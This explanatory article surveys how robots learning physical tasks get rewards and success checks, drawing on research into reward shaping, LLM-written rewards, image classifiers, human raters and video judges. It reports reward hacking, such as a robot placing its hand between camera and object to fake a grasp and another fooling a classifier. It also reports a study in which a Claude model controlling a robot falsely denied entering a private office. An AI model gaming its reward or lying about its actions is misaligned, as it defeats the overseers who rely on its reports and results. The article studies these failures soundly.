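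In another version, the arm held on to the brick and didn't stack it. To finish stacking, it had to let go, which meant losing the grasping reward before it started to receive the stacking reward. With the published values, holding the brick gives a reward of 0.25 per step and having it stacked gives 1 per step, so stacking early is clearly better over a whole episode. A learner can therefore get stuck before it finds the best policy, even when the reward function correctly ranks that policy highest. Potential-based shaping wouldn't necessarily fix this, since it also penalises letting go if the potential drops.

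Popov and colleagues avoided most of the shaping by starting episodes at random points in the runs of a policy that could already do the task. The plain reward for stacked bricks was then enough. Learning took a million steps, compared with just under ten million for the shaped reward from the usual start. The method first requires a trained policy or a human demonstrator to produce those starting points.

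A reward learned from people's judgments, rather than written by hand, can also fail. In a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, people picked the better of two short video clips, over many pairs, and the system learned a reward from their choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the screen. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

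The brick reward measured the wrong point, although it used exact positions. The people judging the hand knew what a grasp was but couldn't see whether one had happened, and a hand-written check that relied on the same camera could have made the same mistake. In a kitchen, such a check might count an egg as plated when the spatula is only holding it in front of the plate.

Learned rewards have their own failure modes, but they can be quicker to produce than hand-written ones. The OpenAI team spent two hours writing a reward for a simulated backflip. They found the resulting flip much less elegant than one trained on about 900 human judgements, which took under an hour to collect.

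### Four numbers and thirty designers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training in the field a small design problem to find out how often they make such mistakes. The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five master's students and seven undergraduates from four American research universities. All had either worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

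The task took place in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps, and its goal was to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and after drinking it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Each participant had about an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

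Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy did as well as the best policy for the real task. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did. So 53% of the participants wrote a reward that failed in at least one layout, even though they knew the corners would vary.

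The usual cause was ranking situations by how good they are. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The agent receives the reward at every step, so the best policy under these numbers is to stay at the water and keep drinking, earning 0.3 each step and never eating. Rewarding each lift of the egg is the same mistake. Most participants (83%) ranked situations this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

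Designers can also *overfit* a reward by tuning it until it works with one learning algorithm or group of settings but fails with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Booth and colleagues retrained agents with three standard algorithms and found that each of these 15 had dropped at least one reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 over training with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. These tests show that the rewards transferred badly, but they didn't use the participants' own settings, so the participants may still have chosen well for their own set-ups.

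Booth and colleagues found similar evidence in a larger computer experiment. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the grid task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The fact that a reward works is therefore weak evidence that it will still work after the algorithm or settings change.

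This was one toy problem, and a class project or an hour in a study isn't the same as months on a robot. But a reward for cooking an egg would need far more than four numbers. Trial and error is also normal, and 22 of the 24 practitioners in a separate survey had used it to refine their most recent reward. In the grid study, 97% of participants shaped the reward even though all the available algorithms could learn from the plain score.

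### The rest of the training environment

People adjust more than the reward until training works. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) argue in *Position* that the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on many robot tasks is the manual work of *environment shaping*. This covers the reward, what the robot observes, what its actions control, where episodes start, which goals it practises and when a failed attempt ends early. They say engineers mostly leave the learning algorithm alone and spend their effort on shaping.

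They tested this by taking standard simulated tasks and removing one piece of shaping at a time. For a robot hand that turns an object, the score fell from 38,777 to 0 with a sparse reward, and also when episodes no longer ended after the hand dropped the object or when every episode started from the same position. A simulated humanoid did fairly well with a sparse reward, scoring 5,237 instead of 7,554. But its score fell to 67 when the policy had to control the motors' turning force directly, and to 0 when it received the simulator's raw state instead of a selected set of measurements. Some shaping was unnecessary or even harmful; for example, a four-legged robot did slightly better when episodes didn't end early.

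The pieces also depend on each other. Park and colleagues tried improving one piece at a time, choosing the best option for each before moving on. This method could get stuck on a combination that could be improved only by changing two or more pieces together.

The researchers measured how much performance depends on shaping, but not how many hours people spend on it, so the claim that shaping takes the most work rests on their experience and on examples. In one example, a robot needs many different loads to practise unloading a dishwasher, but shifting simulated dishes at random mostly leaves them overlapping in impossible ways. Engineers get around such problems with tricks that suit a single task, such as dropping objects from a height to create a random pile. For the egg, somebody would have to produce believable half-cooked eggs in various positions and decide whether an attempt ends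 when the yolk breaks.

### Language models that write the reward

A reward function is a short program, so a language model can write one and software can take over the trial and error. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the code of its simulated environment, without the reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards. The system used each candidate that ran without errors to train a policy in simulation, and scored the policy with a *fitness function*, a measure of success that came with the task. It then gave GPT-4 the best candidate and a summary of how the value of each term had changed during training, and requested 16 improved versions. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches, for up to 400 candidates per task.

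Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' human designers on 24 of 29 simulated tasks, most of which involved robot hands. The training settings had been chosen to suit the human-written rewards, but Eureka had the advantage of directly optimising the measure used for the comparison. When Eureka wasn't given summaries of each reward term, its average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. These summaries can show, for instance, that a term never changes and so probably isn't teaching the robot anything.

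Ma and colleagues also started some searches from human-written rewards, and the search improved even poor ones. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. This fits Booth and colleagues' observation that participants understood hunger and thirst but chose the wrong numbers for the reward.

*DrEureka* (2024), by some of the same researchers, extended the method to real robots. The language model also chose how much to vary the simulator's physics during training, and one resulting policy let a four-legged robot balance and walk on a yoga ball. *EvoNav* (2026) uses a similar loop for robot navigation.

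The search has since become more efficient. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let an AI agent read the full record of earlier attempts, including the failures, and decide what to try next. In an older type of search that they examined, 77% of the candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor informed a later attempt. On ten simulated tasks for a pair of robot hands, the agent's rewards led to an average success rate of 91.8%. Eureka reached 79.2% with the same language model and the same limit of 128 candidates, and the sparse reward alone reached 1.4%. But the agent needs a capable model. The search gained almost nothing with one that didn't reason before answering.

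Rewards written by language models can fail just as human ones do. Wang and colleagues studied them mostly in small grid worlds and found two common faults: the model misinterpreted the information available to its code, or it rewarded intermediate steps so heavily that the agent could score well without finishing the task. In a task that required getting past lava, a reward written in a single attempt lowered the success rate from 64% to 38%. Feedback from short training runs helped a lot elsewhere. In a task with a key and a locked door, the success rate was 2.3% without shaping and 97.6% after the model revised its reward. But much of the benefit may come from telling the model about common mistakes. When the single-attempt and revised versions both received this advice from the start, the advantage of revising was no longer statistically reliable.

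One of their automatic warnings would catch the egg-lifting loop. It triggers when the average reward is high but the success rate is below 20%, as with a robot that earns 2.0 per episode and never serves an egg. But the warning only works if something other than the reward measures whether the egg has been served.

Writing the reward is also only part of environment shaping. Park and colleagues tested Eureka on a four-legged walking robot. Eureka did about as well as human designers when it designed only the reward, only the observations or only the actions. When it designed the reward and the observations together, it scored 0.196, compared with 0.973 for the human design. When it designed all three, it didn't produce working code. Park and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4, so a current model might do much better. But Li, Tan and Wang also left everything except the reward fixed.

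All these searches need a simulator, because judging a single reward means training a policy with it. In a real kitchen, at 800 eggs per training run as before, testing 128 candidates would take almost a year, and testing Eureka's 400 would take about three years. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes a less demanding approach, in which a language model rewrites the robot's control program after each attempt, without reinforcement learning. The paper predicts lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from a lot of practice.

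The searches also need someone to supply the measure of success. For a robot hand, that can be a line of code comparing an object's position with its target. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many open-ended tasks have no such measure. For one skill, they used written comments from a person who watched a simulated humanoid run instead. Most of the 20 people who compared the results preferred the new gait, although it was slightly slower. Li, Tan and Wang note that their agent receives only text and numbers, so it can fail to detect that a policy scores well by moving unnaturally. If success means only that the egg ends up on the plate, the search will find rewards that achieve this, even if the egg is inedible.

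## How can a machine tell that a physical task is done?

A *success check* marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, with no points for progress. When the task is frying an egg, an attempt passes only if a properly fried egg is on the plate.

Designers use checks as sparse rewards, to count how often a finished policy works, and to tell a robot when to stop. A low success rate can reveal a bad reward, as with the robot that lifts its egg forever. But the success rate is measured with the check, so a person has to look at the plate to find out whether the check itself is wrong.

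### Reading the answer from a simulator

A simulator's privileged state allows exact checks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim, a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The company, which tests AI models, published it in November 2026. These are the success checks for four of its ten tasks, with examples of poor work that would meet the stated conditions:

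| Task | Condition for success | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pour-over coffee | At least 150 ml through the dripper, at most 5% spilled | Lukewarm water |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, hands away | A chipped plate |
| Watering plants | At least 60 ml in every pot, at most 20% spilled | A flooded pot |
| Toy piano | The last key presses match the melody | Wrong notes beforehand |

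Without the phrase "hands away," a robot could pass the test by holding the dish in the rack, much as a spatula can hold an egg in front of a plate.

Each model gets five practice episodes per task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. A success earns 100 points and partial progress earns fewer. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 on average and succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41. The scores exceed the success rates because a failed episode earned about a quarter of full marks on average. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, but only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

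Conditions like these also don't account for damage unless someone adds a check for it. In a simulated test by Balaji and colleagues, a policy trained on human demonstrations wiped the counter successfully in every attempt but avoided significant damage in only 35% of them. *RoboEval* (2025), a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, also measures how the robot behaves. Those measurements remain informative even when success rates no longer distinguish between policies.

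For food, the simulator needs a definition of "cooked". OmniGibson's *Object States* documents the definitions in one of the simulators that Balaji and colleagues used. An object counts as cooked once the highest temperature it has ever reached passes a threshold, and the definition of burnt has the same form. Using the highest temperature makes sense, because a cooked egg doesn't become raw again when it cools. With these definitions, a check for the egg could be

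$$\text{OnTop}(\text{egg}, \text{plate}) \,\wedge\, \text{Cooked}(\text{egg}) \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{Burnt}(\text{egg}) \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{ToggledOn}(\text{stove})$$

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The software can evaluate this instantly, but cooking time plays no part in it. An egg that touches the threshold for a moment passes, and so does one that spends the next hour just short of burning.

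Other simulators are even cruder. AI2-THOR, which simulates the rooms of a house, marks a potato as cooked when the microwave containing it is switched on. A policy trained there could learn to switch on the microwave and take the potato straight out. Someone also has to write a check for every new task, and the essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* notes that this work gets harder as developers scale up their simulations.

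### Sensors and human judges

A robot in a real kitchen can't read the exact state of objects directly, as it could in a simulator, so any check that a task is done has to start with a measurement. Earlier projects needed different equipment for each new task. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras to follow liquids, motion-capture systems to track objects, and accelerometers to tell whether a door was open.

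Two kitchen scales would provide much of the information needed to check the coffee task. Suppose the kettle ends up 160 g lighter and the vessel under the dripper 150 g heavier. A millilitre of water weighs about a gram, so about 150 ml reached the vessel and 10 ml, or 6%, is missing. The scales can't show whether the robot spilled the missing water, which would make the attempt a failure, or the coffee grounds soaked it up, which would not be the robot's fault.

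Cooks use several senses to tell when food is done. O'Reilly's *Time and Temperature*, a chapter on the science of cooking, recommends checking the inside of a steak with a thermometer and judging cookies by colour and smell. A robot could also use a thermometer on a steak, but pushing one into an egg would break a runny yolk.

People can judge many results at a glance, so researchers often score real trials themselves. When Balaji and colleagues moved their policies to a real arm, they no longer had the simulator's damage scores, so they looked for breakage, spills and unsafe contact instead. That kind of inspection could miss a hairline crack. In a kitchen, judging may add little to the human work of training, since somebody has to clean the pan after every egg anyway. Once the robot can reset the scene by itself, a person has to be there just to judge.

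A robot's own account is not enough to show that a task is done. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), Claude models controlled a simulated robot in everyday situations, and in 62 of 100 runs Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office even though it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but it is a good reason to base a success check on evidence other than the robot's account.

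### Learning a success check from images

A *classifier* can do part of the human judge's job. This neural network takes an image and outputs the probability that it shows a success. Singh and colleagues used classifiers to train a real robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, and slide a book into a gap on a shelf. Their method needed a new classifier for each task, and it predates general vision-language models that can grade a robot's progress.

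The reward was essentially the logarithm of the classifier's probability of success. A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6. This turns a yes-or-no judgement into a graded reward that is higher for images that look closer to success. The researchers also trained the classifier on blends of images, which made its output change gradually.

An imperfect check can work better than a perfect one. In a simulated door-opening task, nearly all training runs failed when the robot was rewarded only for true success. That reward was always correct, but it came too rarely for the robot to learn much from it. The full method reached a success rate of nearly 100%.

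However, a robot can learn to fool a classifier that stays fixed during training, which is a form of reward hacking. The classifier has learned from a limited set of successes and failures, so its output for an unfamiliar image can be badly wrong. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot instead learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that raised the classifier's probability of success to 1.0 while the object was still off the marker.

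A designer can't prevent this by supplying examples of every possible failure, because nobody can list them all in advance. Singh and colleagues used images from the robot's own practice as examples of failure and kept retraining the classifier. If the robot found a way to trick the classifier, images of the trick soon appeared among the failures. Some of the practice images showed real successes and were therefore mislabeled, but the classifier also kept seeing the original examples of success. Used alone, this approach can need thousands of success images.

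To manage with fewer, the robot occasionally showed a person an image and asked whether the task was done. It chose the image that the classifier had rated most likely to show success since the last question. This worked better here than the common method of asking about the images the classifier is least sure of. A failure can mislead the robot only if the classifier gives it a high score, so the high-scoring images are the ones worth checking.

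Each task started with 80 images of success. The person then answered 25 questions over about one and a half hours of practice for the mug, 50 over about four hours for the cloth, and 75 over about three hours for the book. The table gives success rates over ten trials of each finished policy.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Practice images as failures | Questions to a person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
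| Mug onto coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

For the cloth, the researchers also tried a hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from its final position. This reward needed only the arm's own position sensors, but the gripper's position gave too little information about the cloth. The robot moved its gripper in a straight line to the final position and failed to drape the cloth.

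For the egg, collecting 80 photographs and answering 50 questions would take modest effort. The classifier could learn to recognise an unbroken yolk on a plate, and perhaps a burnt edge. But the inside of the yolk would be hidden from both the classifier and the person answering the questions.

### When half of the rewards go to failures

A check that is right 95% of the time can still reward as many failures as successes. Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the check passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and 950 fail. On average, the check passes 47.5 successes and 47.5 failures.

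In general, if the robot succeeds with probability $p$, and the check passes a fraction $s$ of successes and $f$ of failures, the share of rewards that go to real successes is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

| Robot's true success rate | Share of rewards going to real successes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

Rewarding failures by mistake is worst at the start of training, when successes are rarest. If a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the check passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures, only half of the rewards go to real successes. Catching every success would raise that share to just 51%, while passing only 1% of failures would raise it to 83%. For the share to reach 95%, the check could pass only about one failure in 380.

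The harm from false rewards depends on whether they are random. If the check has a 5% chance of misjudging any attempt, a success earns 0.95 on average and a failure 0.05. A better policy still earns more, so the errors only slow learning. But suppose the check always passes one kind of failure, such as an egg that the spatula is holding in front of the plate. That failure earns 1 every time, while a properly served egg averages 0.95, so the robot learns to hold up the egg. An average error rate measured before training can miss this problem, because the failure may be very rare until the robot learns that it is rewarded.

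Even random errors matter when designers use the check to choose which attempts a new policy should copy. In the example, half of the chosen attempts would be failures. The errors would also raise the measured success rate to 9.5% when the true rate is 5%. A researcher who knows $s$ and $f$ can correct the measured rate by subtracting $f$ and dividing by $s - f$, which gives (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.05. The correction stops working if the robot starts to fail in new ways that the check passes more often.

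### What five successes in five attempts can show

Even with a perfect check, a few trials are weak evidence of how reliable a robot is. If a robot fries five eggs well in five attempts, its measured success rate is 100%, but a robot that succeeds only 57% of the time would also get five in a row about 6% of the time.

A *confidence interval* gives a range of true success rates that fit the result. One common version for yes-or-no trials is the 95% Wilson interval:

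$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured success rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96. When every trial succeeds, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to $n/(n + z^2)$. With five successes in five trials, the lower end is 5/8.84, so the interval runs from 57% to 100%. Ten out of ten gives 72% to 100%, and a hundred out of a hundred gives 96% to 100%.

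Singh and colleagues ran ten trials per policy, which is enough to distinguish a 0% success rate from 100%, but not to establish that 100% on the mug task was better than 60%. The confidence interval for six successes in ten trials is 31% to 83%. That interval covers only the trained policy they tested. Retraining from scratch might produce a better or worse one, and in their simulated experiments the results of some methods varied a lot from run to run.

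AA-Robotics-Sim scores each model on 100 episodes, enough that the gap between 61 successes and 43 is probably more than luck. The gap between 43 and 41 is too small to tell which model is better. But all ten scored episodes of a task start from the same practice notes, so one bad set of notes could spoil all ten, and the evidence is weaker than 100 independent trials would be.

Estimating a success rate precisely takes many trials. In introducing RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, NVIDIA uses a slightly more cautious formula to calculate that a 90% success rate over 70 trials leaves a range of 80.5% to 95.9% for the true rate. Narrowing that range to about two points either side takes 1,030 trials. At 288 eggs a day, 70 trials would take about six hours of continuous frying, and 1,030 would take more than three and a half days.

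Rare failures take even longer to rule out. Toyota Research Institute (2019) uses the example of a home robot that loads the dishwasher and breaks one dish a week. If the household uses 20 dishes a day, the robot handles 140 a week and succeeds with 99.3% of them. That rate would look excellent on most benchmarks, but the household would lose about 52 dishes a year. To show with 95% confidence that a robot breaks fewer than one dish in 140, a tester would have to watch it load about 420 in a row without breaking any.

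### Checks that come late or destroy the food

Cutting an egg open shows whether the yolk is right, but nobody can then serve it whole. This matters less in training, where the eggs don't need to be served. The harder problem is that the robot must decide when to take the egg off the heat before anyone cuts it. Because the cut can supply a reward only after that decision, the policy has to learn to predict the result from what it can observe in time, such as the look of the white, the temperature of the pan and the minutes that have passed. Timing still matters once the egg is off the heat, because it keeps cooking in its own heat on the plate.

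A designer could also test a camera-based check by cutting open a sample of the eggs it passes. If three out of 30 are raw in the middle, the best estimate is that 10% of the passes are wrong, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 26%. Somebody would have to keep cutting eggs open as training continues, because a changed policy may undercook them in a way that the camera can't detect.

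For some qualities, the only real test is for someone to eat the dish. This delays the reward, but the software can store the attempt and add the reward later. Interpreting the diner's reaction is harder. Someone who leaves half an egg may have found it too salty, or may be full.

Food poisoning is harder to trace, because it can appear hours or days after a meal, when the person has eaten several other things. It should also be rare, so a robot would have to serve thousands of meals before the absence of illness was good evidence that its cooking was safe. Cooks therefore check the temperature in the middle of the food, but for a fried egg this means piercing the yolk with a probe.

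## Can people or AI models supply the reward instead?

A person can look at each fried egg and score it, so nobody has to write a formula for a good one. But training can take hundreds of attempts, and scoring them all by hand is slow. Researchers often have people score a limited number of attempts, then train a *reward model*, a network that predicts the scores people would give. They can also have a vision-language model judge the attempts from video.

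### Scoring a peel twice a second

In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to peel fruit and vegetables. Checking only whether the arm had removed a peel would miss most of what matters, because the peel could still be too thick, too short or ragged. The arm had two cameras and a force sensor near the knife. A person steered it through 150 strokes on apples and 200 on potatoes, and the researchers trained a policy to copy those strokes.

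One expert then scored the recordings in two ways. Twice a second, the expert gave the peel one of six labels, most of them for thickness, from too thin to excessive. The expert also gave each whole peel a score from 0 (discard) to 9 (long and thin). Lookup tables turned both into numbers between 0 and 1. For example, a slightly thick slice earned 0.8 on an apple but 0.5 on a potato. The reward at each moment was

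$$r = \alpha\,q + (1-\alpha)\,p$$

where $q$ is the number for thickness, $p$ is the number for the whole peel, and $\alpha$ is 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. A moment of ideal thickness in an apple peel worth 0.6 overall earned 0.85 + 0.09 = 0.94. When $q$ fell below 0.1, the reward was just $q$, so a handsome peel couldn't make up for a deep gouge.

The reward model learned to predict $r$ from the images, the force readings and the robot's action. For pairs of strokes left out of training, its ranking matched the expert's more than 90% of the time.

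The researchers used the reward to improve the policy without further practice. They froze the policy and trained a small second network to predict the difference between the policy's action and the person's action in the recording. The robot adds this correction to each action. In training, each recorded moment was weighted in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward at that moment and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward matters. If $\beta$ were 2, a moment with a reward of 1 would count about four times as much as one with a reward of 0.3. The corrected policy therefore favours what the person did in the highest-reward moments, but it cannot try strokes that nobody demonstrated.

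| Training | Apple: success | Apple: mean score | Potato: success | Potato: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Correction from thickness labels | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Correction from whole-peel scores | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Correction from both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

A peel counted as a success if it scored above 3. Each success rate comes from only five trials, so the 95% interval is 23% to 88% for the copied apple policy and 57% to 100% for the corrected one. The overlap leaves some doubt about whether the correction raised the success rate. The rise in the mean score from 3.8 to 7.1 is more convincing. The gap between 0% and 100% on apples is also more convincing, and it suggests that whole-peel scores aren't enough by themselves. One likely reason is that a single score for a stroke doesn't show which moments were good, so the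 network also copies the bad moments of a good peel.

One expert provided all the labels, so the reward model learned that person's idea of a good peel. Lin and colleagues say that modelling disagreement between annotators remains an open problem. They set the lookup tables and weights by hand for each kind of produce, so people still wrote part of this reward.

### What tasters can teach

A person can judge a peel by looking at it, but some qualities of food require tasting. In 2017, researchers at Google used tasters' ratings to improve a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. Software chose the recipes, and people baked them. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, by Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, describes 144 rounds of baking and tasting, 90 in Pittsburgh and 54 at the company's headquarters in California.

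The software used *Bayesian optimisation*, a search method for problems where each trial is slow or costly. It fits a statistical model to the ratings so far to estimate how good each possible recipe would be and how uncertain each estimate is. It then picks the recipe with the largest expected improvement, which may be one already predicted to be good or one unlike any tried so far.

In Pittsburgh, about 31 people returned a form at each tasting, and each rated about ten recipes against a standard cookie. In California, the cookies were one of the lunchtime desserts, and diners could rate them on a tablet on the way out. Diners submitted only about seven ratings per 100 cookies served, but the median recipe received about 56 ratings. The best recipe averaged 5.4 out of 7.

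Tasters at the two sites preferred different cookies. The best-rated Pittsburgh recipe contained a quarter of a teaspoon of cayenne pepper, while the statistical model's estimate of the ideal amount for California was practically zero. The California kitchens also chilled the dough overnight, and people ate the cookies in a different setting, so the difference may not come from taste alone. Many tasters liked the cayenne, but others didn't. Kochanski and colleagues call optimising the average rating a clear limitation of their experiment.

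A dish can get the highest average rating without being anyone's favourite. Suppose half the diners give a runny yolk 9 out of 10 and a firm one 2, and the other half do the reverse. Both eggs average 5.5. If everyone gives a half-set yolk 6, a robot rewarded according to the average rating learns to serve half-set yolks to everybody.

The alternative is to optimise for each person separately. *Improving Robotic Cooking using Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Junge, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm at the University of Cambridge that makes omelettes from whole eggs. The software adjusted five settings: the shakes of salt, the shakes of pepper, the whisking time, the amount of mixing in the pan and the cooking time. People scored each omelette's flavour, appearance and texture from 0 to 10. The robot made 73 omelettes for the study, and the software looked for the best settings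 for each of eight people.

For four of the tasters, each score influenced the next omelette, and they couldn't change a score afterwards. The other four rated ten omelettes with settings chosen in advance, and could revise their scores until the end. Three of these people tasted the same ten, and the software worked out separate settings for each person. Junge and colleagues report larger improvements with the fixed set of ten. But their measure multiplies the rise in a person's scores by how much the settings varied, and the settings varied more than twice as much in the fixed sets, so some of the advantage comes from how they measured it.

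Ten to fifteen omelettes is a lot for one person to eat, and Junge and colleagues advise against spreading the tasting over several days because people forget what they are comparing. Ten to fifteen ratings can help adjust five settings, but not the thousands or millions of numbers in a neural network. The toaster robot needed about 800 attempts to learn a movement much simpler than frying an egg. In both food projects, the bakers or the robot's program could already carry out the recipe, and the ratings only fine-tuned it.

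Sensors may eventually replace some human tasting. The University of Cambridge's *Taste of the future* describes a later robot chef that tastes food as it cooks, but its developers list sweet and oily foods as future work.

### Measuring how much of the food has changed

For some cooking steps, a camera can measure progress directly. Mandikal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Mash, Spread, Slice! Learning to Manipulate Object States via Visual Spatial Progress*, present SPARTA, a system that learns tasks such as spreading ketchup on bread, mashing a banana and slicing a cucumber. Its vision software, which includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, marks each region of the food as done or not done. The main part of the reward for each step is

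$$R_t = \frac{D_{t+1} - D_t}{U_t}$$

where $D_t$ is the finished area before the step, $D_{t+1}$ is the finished area after it, and $U_t$ is the unfinished area before it. If 60% of the bread is bare and one stroke covers another 12%, the reward is 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2. Brushing over a covered patch earns nothing. The formula also avoids the loop in which a robot keeps lifting and lowering an egg. With 20% of the bread bare, scraping sauce off another 10% costs 0.5, and putting it back earns only 0.33.

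A real robot arm learned spreading in 40 attempts, which took about three hours. Mashing and slicing took about an hour and a half. The researchers used no simulator or human demonstrations, but they simplified the problem. The policy chose only where to act, and a fixed routine performed the brush stroke, press or cut. For mashing and slicing, the robot practised on clay because it was easier to reset.

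Averaged over the objects in the results, the trained policy finished 64% of the area, compared with 22% for random actions. An untrained rule that always moved towards the most unfinished food reached 61%, so most of the benefit came from the map of what was left to do. Training helped more on some jobs that needed a thin tool, such as coating bread with a brush.

Mandikal and colleagues also trained a policy with a yes-or-no reward based on GPT-4o's answers to questions such as whether the bread was fully coated. The policy averaged 11% and did worse than random actions on every object. They suggest that weak or unstable rewards can leave a policy stuck repeating poor behavior, while random actions at least keep moving around the food.

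Egg white turns from clear to opaque as it sets, so this kind of reward could track that change. But it would still count the egg white as finished after it turned rubbery, so a designer would need to add another term to make the robot stop in time.

### A general judge for robot videos

SPARTA's reward suits tasks where a change spreads visibly across an object. Many other tasks need a judge that can score a video of an attempt against any instruction. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to give such scores, from 1 to 5, in *RoboReward*. A 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means the final scene meets every requirement.

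Training such a judge requires examples of failure, but most public collections of robot videos show successes. Lee and colleagues turned these successes into failures by cutting videos short, so that a robot placing a mug in a sink might stop halfway. They also paired full videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot. Language models wrote and checked the new examples, and people verified those used in the final test.

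The test covered 2,831 attempts and 22 models. The better of the two RoboReward models was off by an average of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, 0.91 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which is built for robotics, and 1.61 for the worst model. Newer general models may do better. Without the manufactured failures, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Accuracy also varied widely with the robot and the scene. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one set of videos and 1.37 on another.

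Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The arm started with a policy that rarely succeeded and practised for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts. They tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
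| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials, the gap between 50% and 75% could be luck, but the gap between 10% and 50% probably isn't. The two models' average errors differed by only about a quarter of a point, yet the robot learned to move the monkey with one and barely improved with the other. As with success checks, a model can have a low average error and still consistently reward one kind of failure.

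In Lee and colleagues' simulated experiments, rewards from a learned progress score worked better than rewards from a learned yes-or-no judgement. This fits the earlier classifier results, in which graded probabilities helped a robot that seldom succeeded. However, the real-world tasks were short, and the last image clearly showed whether the robot had succeeded, whereas an image of an egg doesn't reliably show whether it has been salted.

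### Closing an empty drawer

A task with several steps can look finished when the robot has skipped one. For example, a robot told to put an object in a drawer can close the drawer while it's still empty, and the final image will look almost the same as if it had done the task. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model built to deal with this problem.

Their model has a memory, so its score depends on what happened earlier in the attempt as well as the current image. To teach it that order matters, they cut successful demonstrations into segments and swapped two of them, so that the drawer might close before the object went in. They set the target score to zero from the first misplaced segment onwards. On new demonstrations, the model scored the correct order higher than a scrambled one 90% of the time. An earlier reward model, ReWiND, did so 55% of the time, little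 better than guessing.

A policy can still find mistakes in the reward model as it practises, so Chen and colleagues gave the system a separate signal for whether each attempt had succeeded. If the policy fails a task three times in a row but scores above 0.65 at some point in each attempt, the software retrains the reward model to give those attempts lower scores. Average success on 18 simulated tasks fell from 31.8% to 28.4% without this correction, and to 24.3% without the scrambled demonstrations. A bad reward model can also make a policy worse. Copying demonstrations gave 7.8% success, and further practice with rewards from LIV, an older model that matches images to text, lowered that to 2.9%.

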